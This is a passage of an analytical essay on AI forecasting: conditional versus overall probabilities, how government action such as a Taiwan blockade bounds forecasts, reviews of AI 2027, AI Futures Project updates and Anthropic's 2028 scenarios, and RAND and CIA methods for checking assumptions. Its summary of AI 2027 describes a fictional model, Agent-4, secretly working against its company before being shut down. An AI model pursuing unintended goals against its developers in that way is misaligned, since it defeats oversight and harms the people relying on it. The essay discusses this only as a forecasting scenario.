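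A forecast should therefore list both the results that would count against its thesis and the circumstances in which results would not count either way. Shin (2026), in *What Capital After Labor?*, provides both lists for a forecast about AI and work. The thesis is that AI breaks the link between hours worked and value produced, so firms that judge staff by output will do better than firms that judge them by time. Shin predicts that by 2032 the output-based firms will be ahead by 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points in the growth of total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used. Shin accepts that a failure of this forecast would refute the central thesis, and sets out falsifiability conditions and boundary specifications for the theorems behind it. Without the boundary specifications, a war that ruined both groups of firms would count as a refutation. The falsifiability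 conditions are also needed, because without them no result would count against the thesis.

### Inputs, mechanisms and measurements

When a government's action violates a boundary condition, the forecaster may have to change an input, the thesis or how they measure the result.

An *input condition* changes a quantity that the thesis already includes, such as the price of AI tools. It is a boundary condition in the physicist's sense, like the temperature at the end of the metal rod. Suppose Washington puts a heavy tariff on imported chips, AI vendors raise their prices, and growth in AI use halves for a year. As with a small tax on AI services, the forecaster keeps the thesis and recalculates. At the slow pace of 0.40 points a month, the share would rise from 24.6% in October 2026 to 35% in December 2028 without the tariff. With one year at half that pace, it would reach only 32.6% by December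 2028 and would not reach 35% until June 2029, six months late. At the faster pace of 0.69 points a month, the same halving would still leave the share at about 38% in December 2028, and the forecast would come true.

A *mechanism condition* breaks the causal process that the thesis describes. Suppose a long blockade makes chips so scarce that the American government allocates AI computing power itself, and gives it to the armed forces, the power grid and hospitals. Whether a restaurant used AI would then depend on officials, whatever its competitors were doing. The forecaster could not fix the old forecast by entering a higher price, because price would no longer determine who got the tools. Similarly, in early 1942 the American government stopped the production of civilian cars and rationed those already built. A forecast of car sales based on incomes and prices would have been useless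 that year, even if it had been good in 1940. After a blockade like this, the forecaster has to drop the thesis and has no forecast to publish until they have built another, starting from the stock of chips and the rules for sharing them out.

A *measurement condition* leaves the thesis intact but makes the measured quantity meaningless as a test of it. Suppose the tax authorities required every employer to file payroll taxes through an AI assistant. Almost every firm could then truthfully tell the Census Bureau that it used AI, and the share would jump to nearly 100%. The forecast of at least 35% would come true, but this would not show whether firms adopt AI because it is cheap and their competitors have it. The forecaster would need a new measure, such as the share of firms using AI for something the law does not require. Shin's forecast has a similar weakness, because a government that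 made all its firms judge staff by output would leave no time-based firms in that country to compare them with.

The same state action can fall under different headings depending on its severity and the forecaster's thesis. A two-month blockade might only raise prices for a while, whereas a two-year one could lead to rationing. A forecaster who thinks that most small firms will use AI only through software they already own might treat even a steep rise in chip prices as a change of input, as long as the vendors absorb the cost. A forecaster who has only extended a trend line has no way to classify a blockade, because the line does not include any causes that the blockade could change or break.

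It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a state action changed an input. South Korea began to phase in a 52-hour limit on the working week in 2018. Shin found that overhead spending among 365 listed Korean firms rose from 18.3% of revenue in 2018 to 20.1% in 2020, but concludes that it was probably rising for reasons other than the law. The law applied to firms in phases according to their number of employees, and when Shin grouped them that way, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Grouping them by revenue instead gave an estimated effect of 1.56 percentage points. A forecaster who had named the 52-hour limit as a boundary condition might have revised the forecast unnecessarily.

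### How far apart are the two numbers?

Let F again stand for "at least 35% of American firms use AI by December 2028", and let C stand for "no boundary condition is crossed before then". C covers only the conditions the forecaster has listed. If an unlisted disaster keeps firms from using AI, the forecast is wrong.

A forecaster who reads the scenarios as boundary conditions publishes P(F | C), while one who reads them as forecasts publishes P(F). The formula from the software company's example connects the two, with C in place of "no blockade":

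P(F) = P(C) × P(F | C) + P(not C) × P(F | not C).

Suppose the forecaster thinks F has a 70% chance if no condition is crossed and a 30% chance if one is, and puts the chance of a crossing at 25%. (These invented figures are unrelated to those for the software company.) The overall probability is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30, or 60%. So the forecaster could hold the same beliefs and report either 70% or 60%, depending on how they treat the scenarios.

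Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, explained conditional probability using bets that are called off if the condition fails. Someone with the beliefs above would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if F comes true, provided that the seller refunds the price if a boundary condition is crossed. Without the refund, they would pay at most 60 cents. A planner who has to invest money in AI before December 2028 usually won't get it back if a boundary condition is crossed.

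Replacing P(C) with 1 − P(not C) in the formula gives the size of the gap:

P(F | C) − P(F) = P(not C) × [P(F | C) − P(F | not C)].

The gap is the chance of a crossing multiplied by how much a crossing would lower the forecast. Here that is 25% of 40 points, or 10 points. If the chance of a crossing were only 5%, the gap would be 2 points, and few people would care which forecast they had. The gap would also be small if crossings were likely but lowered the forecast only slightly, as with a modest tariff. If the crossing were a large subsidy for AI, it would raise the forecast, and the unconditional forecast would be the higher of the two.

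The 30% is the weakest of the three inputs. For an input condition, the forecaster can estimate the probability after a crossing by recalculating, but for a mechanism condition the thesis provides no estimate. If the forecaster knows nothing about what would happen after a crossing, P(F | not C) could be anything from 0 to 1, so P(F) lies between 52.5% and 77.5%. This range is 25 points wide because the chance of a crossing is 25%. If the forecaster is confident only that the probability after a crossing is between 10% and 50%, the range for P(F) shrinks to 55–65%.

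If the chance of a crossing is also uncertain, the range widens again. Suppose specialists on Taiwan and on American AI law put that chance anywhere from 10% to 40%, and nobody can say what would follow a crossing. P(F) could then be as low as 42% or as high as 82%. A forecaster might reasonably prefer to publish the 70%, which at least rests on the evidence about firms, but anyone who acts on it is still exposed to the uncertainty it leaves out.

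### The effect of the horizon

Small yearly risks add up. If the chance of a crossing is 5% each year, given that none has happened yet, the chance of no crossing in n years is 0.95ⁿ. The table shows how this changes the forecast if the probability of F stays at 70% without a crossing and 30% after one.

| Years ahead | Chance of a crossing | Overall probability of F | Range if the value after a crossing is unknown |
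|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 66% | 63–73% |
| 5 | 23% | 61% | 54–77% |
| 10 | 40% | 54% | 42–82% |

At two years, the forecasts under the two readings are 4 points apart, and many decisions would be the same under either. At ten years they are 16 points apart, and a forecaster who can't say what follows a crossing can hardly say whether F is more likely than not. This agrees with Popper's argument. A society may be isolated and stationary enough for a two-year forecast but not nearly enough for a ten-year one.

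The running forecast covers 26 months, and the 25% chance of a crossing used above is equivalent to about 12% a year. The rate is that high because it combines all the listed conditions. At that rate, the chance of a crossing within five years would be almost 50%. A forecaster can lower it by listing fewer conditions, but must then stand by the forecast even if one of the unlisted disruptions occurs.

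Two of the table's assumptions are doubtful. The 30% is probably too low in the last row, because firms have more time to recover from a blockade when the deadline is ten years away. The yearly risk may also rise or fall, particularly if progress in AI provokes governments to act.

### Planning for a scenario

Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. They accept that some inputs, such as trends in computing power, help predict the near future. For the longer term, they think forecasting is useful mainly because it brings scattered information together and clarifies the options. They advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for, especially those that nobody has prepared for yet. Their examples are a crisis over Taiwan and an attack like that of 11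 September 2001.

Planning for a scenario differs from reading it as a prediction or as a boundary condition. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to write up doctors' notes. It can prepare for a blockade by keeping some trained typists, or by finding out whether a smaller model would run on computers it already owns. The hospital doesn't need to know how likely the blockade is, or whether the forecast about American firms would still hold if it happened. The plan is good if the notes still get written when chips run short, and if no blockade happens, that doesn't show the hospital was wrong to plan for one.

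Some scenarios are also worth planning for even though they are not boundary conditions. If a foreign government disabled the hospital's only AI vendor, the hospital would be in serious trouble, but the national share of firms using AI would barely change. In contrast, the rule about filing payroll taxes through an AI assistant would invalidate the national forecast, but few firms would need a contingency plan for it.

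Planners still need some probabilities, because a hospital that prepared for every plausible disaster would have no money left for patients. Sarma and colleagues raise this problem themselves when they discuss how much to spend on preparing for the early arrival of human-level AI. They note that an appeal to catastrophic risks can justify almost any amount of precaution, which takes money from present needs. They recommend looking for actions that help across many scenarios. For the hospital, an agreement with a second AI vendor would be useful in a blockade, a price rise or an ordinary bankruptcy, so it may be worth paying for without estimating how likely any of them is. Keeping a dozen typists on the payroll for years is harder to justify without such an estimate.

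### Publishing both numbers

Planners may object that a conditional forecast covers only the calm future, in which they need the least help, and not the one that worries them. A planner who mistakes a conditional forecast for an unconditional one can also make an expensive mistake, as the software company did.

A forecaster can publish both a conditional probability and an overall one. For example, a forecast might read: "There is a 70% chance that at least 35% of American firms will use AI by December 2028 if none of the listed conditions is crossed, and a 60% chance overall. We put the chance of a crossing at 25%, and the chance of reaching 35% after one at 30%." Readers who trust the forecaster on everything can use the 60%, while those who trust the forecaster on business software but not on Taiwan can replace the 25% with their own estimate. An estimate of 10% would make the overall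 probability 66%, and an estimate of 50% would make it 50%.

Sarma and colleagues give similar advice. They say decision-makers have made too little use of forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a bare probability whether anything they do would change it. They therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the arrival of a capability would shift under different investment or diplomatic policies. A senator deciding on an AI bill, for example, needs one forecast assuming the bill passes and another assuming it fails. But the difference between the two forecasts isn't always an effect of the bill. Congress might be more likely to pass a strict bill after a serious accident, and firms might then use less AI because of the accident rather than the bill.

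Publishing both numbers has two drawbacks. Journalists will often quote only one of them, and the history of RCP8.5 suggests that they will drop the qualification first. The forecaster must also estimate the probability of a crossing, which a specialist in business software may be reluctant to do.

A forecaster who is reluctant to estimate the chance of a crossing can leave it out and still help. Suppose a planner will go ahead with a project only if the chance of reaching 35% is at least 65%. If that chance is 70% without a crossing and 30% with one, the project is worthwhile as long as the chance of a crossing is no more than 12.5%. If the planner assumes the worst, that a crossing would rule out reaching 35%, the limit falls to about 7%. The planner then only has to judge whether the risk is above or below the limit, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

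## How do published AI forecasts treat state action?

Few forecasters publish both a conditional and an overall probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders came close in 2023 by assigning explicit probabilities to war and regulation, but most AI forecasts from 2025 and 2026 treat governments differently.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes humans at every mental task by December 2027. Several of them work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also estimates when AI will reach particular milestones. The group's latest estimates are in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The AI company Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible outcomes of the competition between the United States and China.

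Epoch AI, a research organisation, extends current trends in computing power, investment and test scores in *What Will AI Look Like in 2030?* (2025). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations and institutions change slowly. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, offers five scenarios in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), including an arms race and a turn to diplomacy. The OECD has published four scenarios to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters about when AGI will arrive.

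| Forecast | Mainly about | Place of state action | Size of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Capability | Part of the story, with no probabilities | None |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Capability | Assumes no slowdown | None |
| Epoch AI | Capability | Outside the trend lines | None |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Deployment | Regulation is one cause of slow adoption | None |
| Anthropic | Both | The subject of both stories, with no probabilities | Partial: an American lead of 12 to 24 months, or of a few months |
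| Centre for Future Generations | Both | Part of the stories | None |
| OECD | Capability | Scenarios differ by pace of progress, whatever its cause | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Capability | Left to each forecaster's judgement | None |

Narayanan and Kapoor are the only ones who mainly forecast deployment. Regulation is part of their thesis, since safety rules in fields such as medicine are one reason they expect slow adoption. A new rule for hospitals would therefore require little change to their forecast. They would have to revise it more if governments removed such rules or paid firms to adopt AI quickly.

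Even if they came true, most of the other forecasts would not determine what share of American firms will use AI in December 2028. In *AI 2027*, for example, the leading company keeps its best models for its own research and sells weaker ones.

### The story in *AI 2027*

Governments act throughout *AI 2027*. In mid-2026 China begins to nationalise its AI research. In February 2027 its spies steal a model called Agent-2 from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and the American president authorises cyberattacks in response. By August Washington has tightened controls on chip exports. It also has a plan to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise the company's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. In October a whistleblower reveals evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and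 government officials join a committee to oversee OpenBrain.

The story then has two endings, depending on whether the committee slows down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going. In the "slowdown" ending, it discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning the model has goals its makers did not intend, and shuts it down (AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, 2026).

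The race ending is more of a prediction than the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their scenario a "best guess" and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". They wrote the race ending first, from what seemed most plausible to them, and the slowdown ending afterwards, to show a path by which humans might stay in control. Because they chose that path for its outcome, it doesn't show how likely humans would be to stay in control if a real committee voted to slow down.

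*AI 2027* says that neither of its endings is a recommendation, although it considers slowing down the better choice. A footnote, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, rejects mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, present "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription.

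In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that its medians, the dates by which forecasters think there is a 50% chance of arrival, were somewhat later. Many readers had taken 2027 as the date by which the group expected AGI. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone than AGI, was 2030, but the story has one in March 2027.

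A story that follows the most likely path will usually leave out shocks, even if some shock is likely. Suppose there are ten independent shocks, each with a 10% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance of at least one. But the chance that one particular shock happens and the other nine don't is only 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%. The future with no shocks is therefore at least nine times as likely as any other single future, and an author looking for the most likely story would choose it.

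The state actions in *AI 2027* are mostly reactions to AI. Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan in 2026, and the hawks among them urge action in August 2027, in both cases because America has more chips. The scenario does not include a war over Taiwan fought for reasons that predate AI.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

The AI Futures Project regularly forecasts milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

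That update did not make clear whether its mid-2028 date allowed for governments slowing AI down. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead clarified this in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their supplementary materials had implied that they adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice they had not thought much about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed no such slowdowns. They decided to make their future forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

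Their choice makes sense because, like the senator deciding on an AI bill, a government considering a deal to slow AI down needs a forecast that assumes there won't be one. The AI Futures Project wants governments to slow AI down, and in July 2026 it published a plan for doing so, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan recommends a deal between all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Kokotajlo describes the plan as a proposal and not a prediction, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise.

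However, people with other decisions to make need to know how likely a slowdown is, and the August update gives no estimate. Its forecasters do adjust for other things outside their model. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because of unknown factors. Estimating the likelihood of a slowdown would be as reasonable as adjusting for unknown factors, and it would let readers adjust the forecast themselves.

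The effect of a slowdown would also be fairly easy to estimate. The update includes a simple method based on "coding uplift", the number of times faster that software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. In Kokotajlo's median estimates, the uplift is now 2, uplift minus one doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in about May 2028.

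Suppose a treaty lengthened the doubling time to ten months (an invented figure) for one year. That year would have 1.2 doublings instead of 2.4, and making up the difference afterwards would take six months, moving the forecast to November 2028. The group's full model is more complicated, but since August it has explicitly simulated the leading company's training run. Lifland and colleagues say this lets them predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. They could therefore publish a table showing how various policies would change the forecast.

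The forecast's condition needs to be more precise. It rules out, for example, government intervention to slow AI down. A blockade of Taiwan would cut the supply of chips without having that purpose. AI companies might still progress as fast as was technically feasible with their remaining chips, so a reader can't tell whether the forecast would still apply.

One of the group's methods also depends on deployment, because it uses the leading AI company's revenue to estimate how close AI is to an Automated Coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. If a government banned sales of AI to hospitals and banks, revenue would fall while the models stayed just as capable. Anyone still relying on the past relationship between revenue and capability would then conclude that the Automated Coder was further away than it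 really was.

### Conditional on AGI before 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute also publishes a conditional forecast, but the condition is that AGI will exist before 2100. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives this an 80% chance, using a demanding definition of AGI. If AGI does exist by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

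A forecast "conditional on AGI before 2100" excludes futures in which AGI arrives later or never. Without such a condition, a forecaster who thinks AGI might never arrive would find it hard to give an average date. The forecast still includes futures in which governments intervene, such as one where AGI arrives in 2060 after a war over Taiwan and twenty years of strict regulation.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a long international ban on advanced AI, and the chance of AGI before 2100 is 90% without a ban and 40% with one. The overall chance of AGI before 2100 is then 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40, or 80%. (Apart from the matching total, these figures are invented.) Among the futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, the share with a ban is 0.08 ÷ 0.80, or 10%. Conditioning on AGI arriving before 2100 therefore halves the probability of a ban, because a ban often prevents AGI, whereas conditioning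 on there being no ban reduces it to zero.

The institute's 2050 and Kokotajlo's 2028 are not directly comparable, because they do not both assume freedom from government interference. The milestones also differ, since an Automated Coder needs to excel only at programming. The institute's figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), rather than 50%. The 40% is approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

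### A war that is not about AI

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that forecasters may leave shocks such as wars out of their models, but argues that they should say so clearly and estimate how likely the shocks are if the chances are significant.

The argument depends on how far away advanced AI is. When many people expected AI to take off in 2027, they could reasonably ignore a war that AI did not cause, because there was little time for one to start. Later dates leave more time. When the post appeared, bettors on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Moving a forecast of advanced AI from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029 would therefore raise the chance of an invasion coming first by 15 percentage points. For someone who thought the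 two dates equally likely, and the timing of AI and of an invasion unrelated, that chance would be about 30%.

These odds are rough, and the author thinks 22% may be a bit high. The invasion market may also exclude blockades, which could cut off the chip supply just as effectively. But even if the true chances were half as large, they would be too large to omit without comment.

The author first wrote that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expected AI to take off in the 2030s. Kokotajlo objected that this was misleading, and the author changed the text to say that some of them had median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s. A median of 2034 still leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. The author acknowledges that people who are confident superintelligence will come before 2030 have less reason to worry about a war starting first.

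One complaint in the post is that the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts do not mention the possibility of a conflict. Since August the group has partly addressed this complaint by saying that its forecasts assume no slowdown by governments. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* does not mention a war over Taiwan or give a probability for a war or any other interruption. The group has chosen not to estimate the likelihood of slowdowns, so the remaining disagreement is about whether forecasters should give readers such estimates.

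The author also asks for forecasts of AI progress in the event of a war. These would be useful even to people who have no idea how likely a war is. They would give P(F | not C), the forecast if a boundary condition fails.

### Delay and refutation

Kokotajlo and colleagues offered prizes for alternatives to *AI 2027*. One response, *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, accepts most of their technical assumptions but imagines different political events. A trade war in 2025 leads to a depression. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and TSMC engineers destroy their own factory to keep China from capturing it. The American president limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use. New factories will take more than four years to build, and by the end of 2027 AI progress has become very slow. The author does not consider this the most likely future, but wrote the scenario to show that superhuman AI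 by the end of the decade is not inevitable.

Kokotajlo replied that it was the best entry so far but ended too soon. He accepted that a chip shortage might prevent AGI in 2027. He asked, "But what about 2028 and 2029?" and wanted to know when AGI would arrive in this scenario and what would happen then.

A rough calculation shows why the later years matter. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence is one year away at the end of 2026. If the chip shortage halved the pace of progress, superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2028. Delaying it past 2029 would require the shortage to hold progress below a third of its normal pace for three years. The destruction of TSMC's factory might do that, but the story stops after the first of those years.

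A delay of this kind would make a forecast for 2027 wrong without refuting the thesis behind it, which is roughly that AI will learn to do AI research and that progress will then speed up enormously. The thesis could still prove right if, for example, the factories reopened in 2031 and progress then took off as *AI 2027* describes. Kokotajlo and colleagues had also allowed for a wide range of dates. They thought the progress they described for 2027 might plausibly happen up to five times more slowly, which would take it to the end of 2031 even without a war.

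*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* also contains a development that would count against the thesis. In early 2027, a Chinese company has a model somewhat better than its best human researcher. The company hopes that thousands of copies will work like thousands of extra researchers, but the copies think so much alike that they do the work of about ten very fast colleagues and only triple the speed of research. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of a model at about that level speed up progress fiftyfold. If real companies found that extra copies added so little, Kokotajlo and colleagues would have to change their account of how AI improves, regardless of what happened in Taiwan.

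The story also shows how deployment might continue fairly well after a disaster for AI capability. Businesses still adopt AI quickly by historical standards after the invasion, and in 2027 the increased use of AI tools, some of them years old, helps the economy recover. The forecast that at least 35% of American firms will use AI by December 2028 could easily come true in that world. But running AI for millions of customers also takes chips, and the story does not explain how vendors get enough under the president's limit. Someone revising the deployment forecast after an invasion would first need to work out where those chips would come from.

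### Scenarios that argue for a policy

Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ mainly in what the American government does. In both, Anthropic expects "transformative" AI, which it likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, to have arrived by then. In the first scenario, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models through "distillation", or training a model on another's outputs. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and American AI has spread around the world. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has put them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic uses the scenarios to argue for the policies in the first.

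Anthropic gives neither scenario a probability, so a reader can't use them as forecasts without adding one. The scenarios also leave out other possibilities, such as China catching up despite tighter controls or falling behind even if Washington does nothing. Anthropic gives reasons for doubting that China could catch up under tight controls. For example, it cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This makes it less likely that China would catch up, but Anthropic does not say how much less.

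The case for the policy depends on how much tightening the controls would raise the chance of a long American lead. The paper doesn't estimate that chance with or without tighter controls. Anthropic's two scenarios are compatible with a rise from 20% to 80%, which would be a large effect, and with a rise from 50% to 60%, which might not justify the policy's drawbacks.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* to the paper's choice of only two scenarios and to its assumption that a Chinese model of equal quality would give China the lead in using AI. Chinese firms have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong domestic providers. Ding also doubts Anthropic's claim that armed forces will field new AI capabilities "in weeks, not years", because his research on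 more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that they spread slowly.

The case for chip controls also depends on how soon AI decides the balance of power. The controls may encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would weaken them later. If AI decides the balance by 2028, that drawback comes too late to matter much, but if AI takes ten years or more to have its effect, the harm could outweigh the benefit. Ding's argument is weakest on the possibility that AI will be unlike earlier technologies. He mentions that AI might speed up its own development and spread, but answers mainly with the example of three OpenAI engineers who had to reorganise their work around AI. A reader commented that Ding did not take very rapid improvement seriously.

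Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate, because the policies it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. It could still be right about what would happen with and without those policies. But anyone arguing for a policy has a reason to compare the best future with it to the worst future without it, and the missing probabilities make it hard to tell whether Anthropic has done so.

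The scenarios could still serve as boundary conditions if attached to a definite forecast. An analyst might predict that American models will be at least 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028 if Washington tightens its chip controls by a certain date. The analyst would also have to say how short a lead would show the thesis about chips to be wrong, and what lead to expect without tighter controls. Anthropic partly answers the question of the lead without tighter controls, with "a few months", but does not say what result under tight controls would change its mind.

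Neither scenario is a boundary condition for the forecast about American firms. American businesses can buy American AI in both, so a forecaster could publish the same 35% whichever policy Washington chose. A forecast of the share of Chinese firms using AI would depend on that choice, because tighter chip controls could leave Chinese vendors with too little computing power to serve their customers.

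## How are boundary conditions identified?

Anthropic chose its scenarios to support a policy. To identify boundary conditions, a forecaster has to start instead with what the forecast depends on. Military planners, intelligence analysts, policy modellers and forecasting researchers have each developed a method for finding these dependencies. The methods differ most in how they treat events that are unlikely but would invalidate the forecast.

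### Assumption-Based Planning

In the late 1980s the US Army was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead, mainly by extending current trends. Researchers at RAND thought this was too fragile for uncertain times and developed an alternative. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a five-step method that starts with an existing plan.

The first step is to list the plan's assumptions, meaning its assertions about the future, and pick out those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, 2002) calls these assumptions "load-bearing". An assumption can concern something the organisation cares about deeply without being load-bearing. The Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent heavily on preparing to do so, but it would have fought in much the same way without them. Its assumption that its long-range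 weapons would be effective was load-bearing, because the plan would have been in serious trouble if they were not.

The RAND team found 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight unstated, in the Army's documents and in interviews with the people who wrote them. Of the nine the team published as a sample, arguably only the unstated ones were load-bearing. Dewar and colleagues recommend looking for unstated assumptions in the choices a plan makes. For example, an army that prefers attack to defence must believe something about the world that makes attack the better choice. A promise to train excellent soldiers reveals little, because no army would choose to train bad ones.

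In the second step, planners look for vulnerable assumptions, which are those that a plausible event could break within the period of the plan. For the Army, the team asked 16 people at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible. One person asked whether the United Nations had enough military power to enforce sanctions. If it did, this would threaten the assumption that the American army would keep its main role in maintaining global stability.

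The third step is to choose *signposts*, which are events or thresholds showing that an assumption has failed or is close to failing. Dewar and colleagues give an example from Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The platform would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high, and that depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet oil and gas to 35% of the market. Shell's planners reasoned that a reforming Soviet government might end the limit. They identified possible reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, and in 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser.

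Most signposts are open to interpretation. The United Nations could send troops to one conflict without replacing the United States as the world's policeman. Sarma and colleagues want signposts for AI to be concrete. For example, they would revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI systems could independently complete software projects lasting several weeks.

The last two steps are to identify *shaping actions*, which make an assumption more or less likely to hold, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio, booking the table is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour whether you could borrow their car if yours breaks down is a hedging action. To find hedging actions, planners write a scenario in which an assumption has already failed and work out what they would wish they had done. Each scenario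 is necessarily relevant to the plan because it starts from the failure of one of the plan's assumptions. Dewar says that scenarios organisations buy from consultants are often not relevant to their plans. He does not claim that the set of scenarios is complete.

Applied to the forecast that at least 35% of American firms will use AI by December 2028, the first three steps might produce this table:

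| Assumption | Load-bearing? | How a government could break it | Possible signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors have enough chips to serve small firms | Yes | Blockade Taiwan | Large vendors ration access for paying customers |
| Ordinary firms may buy and use AI | Yes | Require a licence for business use | A bill requiring licences passes one house of Congress |
| Vendors build AI into software that firms already pay for | Yes | Make vendors liable for every mistake their AI makes | Large vendors turn AI features off by default |
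| The Census Bureau keeps asking a comparable question | Yes | Cancel or redesign the survey | The Bureau announces the change |
| The best AI models keep improving | Probably not | Ban the training of larger models | None needed |

The ban on training larger models in the last row would be a drastic state action, but it need not stop more firms from adopting AI. A restaurant that uses a 2026 model to write its menus would still count as a firm using AI, and vendors could keep building products around existing models. A forecast of when AI will automate AI research, however, would depend heavily on what it assumes about such a ban.

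The first three steps work almost as well for forecasts as for plans. Shaping actions mostly don't, because a forecaster can't, for example, keep Taiwan's ports open, and one who tries to influence the outcome is also an advocate. The AI Futures Project is both forecaster and advocate. Its forecasts assume that governments won't slow AI down, but it also promotes a plan for a slowdown, which would make that assumption false.

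Planners write scenarios to find hedging actions. Forecasters have little to hedge, but they can use the same scenarios to make a second forecast, for example of how American firms would use AI during a blockade. They can then publish a *revision rule*, an advance statement of how the forecast will change if a boundary condition is crossed.

The evidence that the method works comes mostly from the people who use it. Dewar accepts that the surprises it has prevented are hard to count. He describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was taken aback when the consultants pointed this out, and agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished that work, so the company was less surprised by the fall but not fully prepared for it.

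### Linchpins and key assumptions

The CIA took up a similar idea in the 1990s. Douglas MacEachin, who ran its analysis from 1993 to 1995, sampled the agency's papers and found that about a third had no discernible argument and another third had a flawed one, according to his colleague Jack Davis. MacEachin asked analysts to name the "drivers", meaning the variables that mattered most, and the "linchpins", meaning the assumptions about those drivers that the argument depended on. In the running forecast, the price of AI tools is a driver, and the assumption that it will keep falling is a linchpin.

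In 1973, Israeli military intelligence relied on a linchpin assumption that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel. Its analysts therefore took Egyptian troop movements near the Suez Canal for an exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. An assumption can change how analysts read the signposts that should warn them it is failing, which is a reason to choose the signposts before any appear.

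American intelligence agencies now teach a technique called the *key assumptions check*. According to a 2009 US government primer, analysts write down their main conclusion and list every premise behind it, stated or not. For each premise, they ask why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions. They keep only the premises the conclusion needs, and note what might undermine them. The primer's example is the 2002 search for the Washington-area sniper. Investigators assumed the sniper was a white man acting alone in a white van, but there were two snipers, neither of them white, in a blue car.

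One of the primer's questions is whether an assumption could have been true in the past but less so now. Applying this question to the running forecast reveals an assumption missing from the table, that firms that start using AI will keep using it. The Census share counts current users, so it could stall if as many firms stopped using AI each month as started. This has not happened while tools have been cheap, but it might if a tariff made them expensive.

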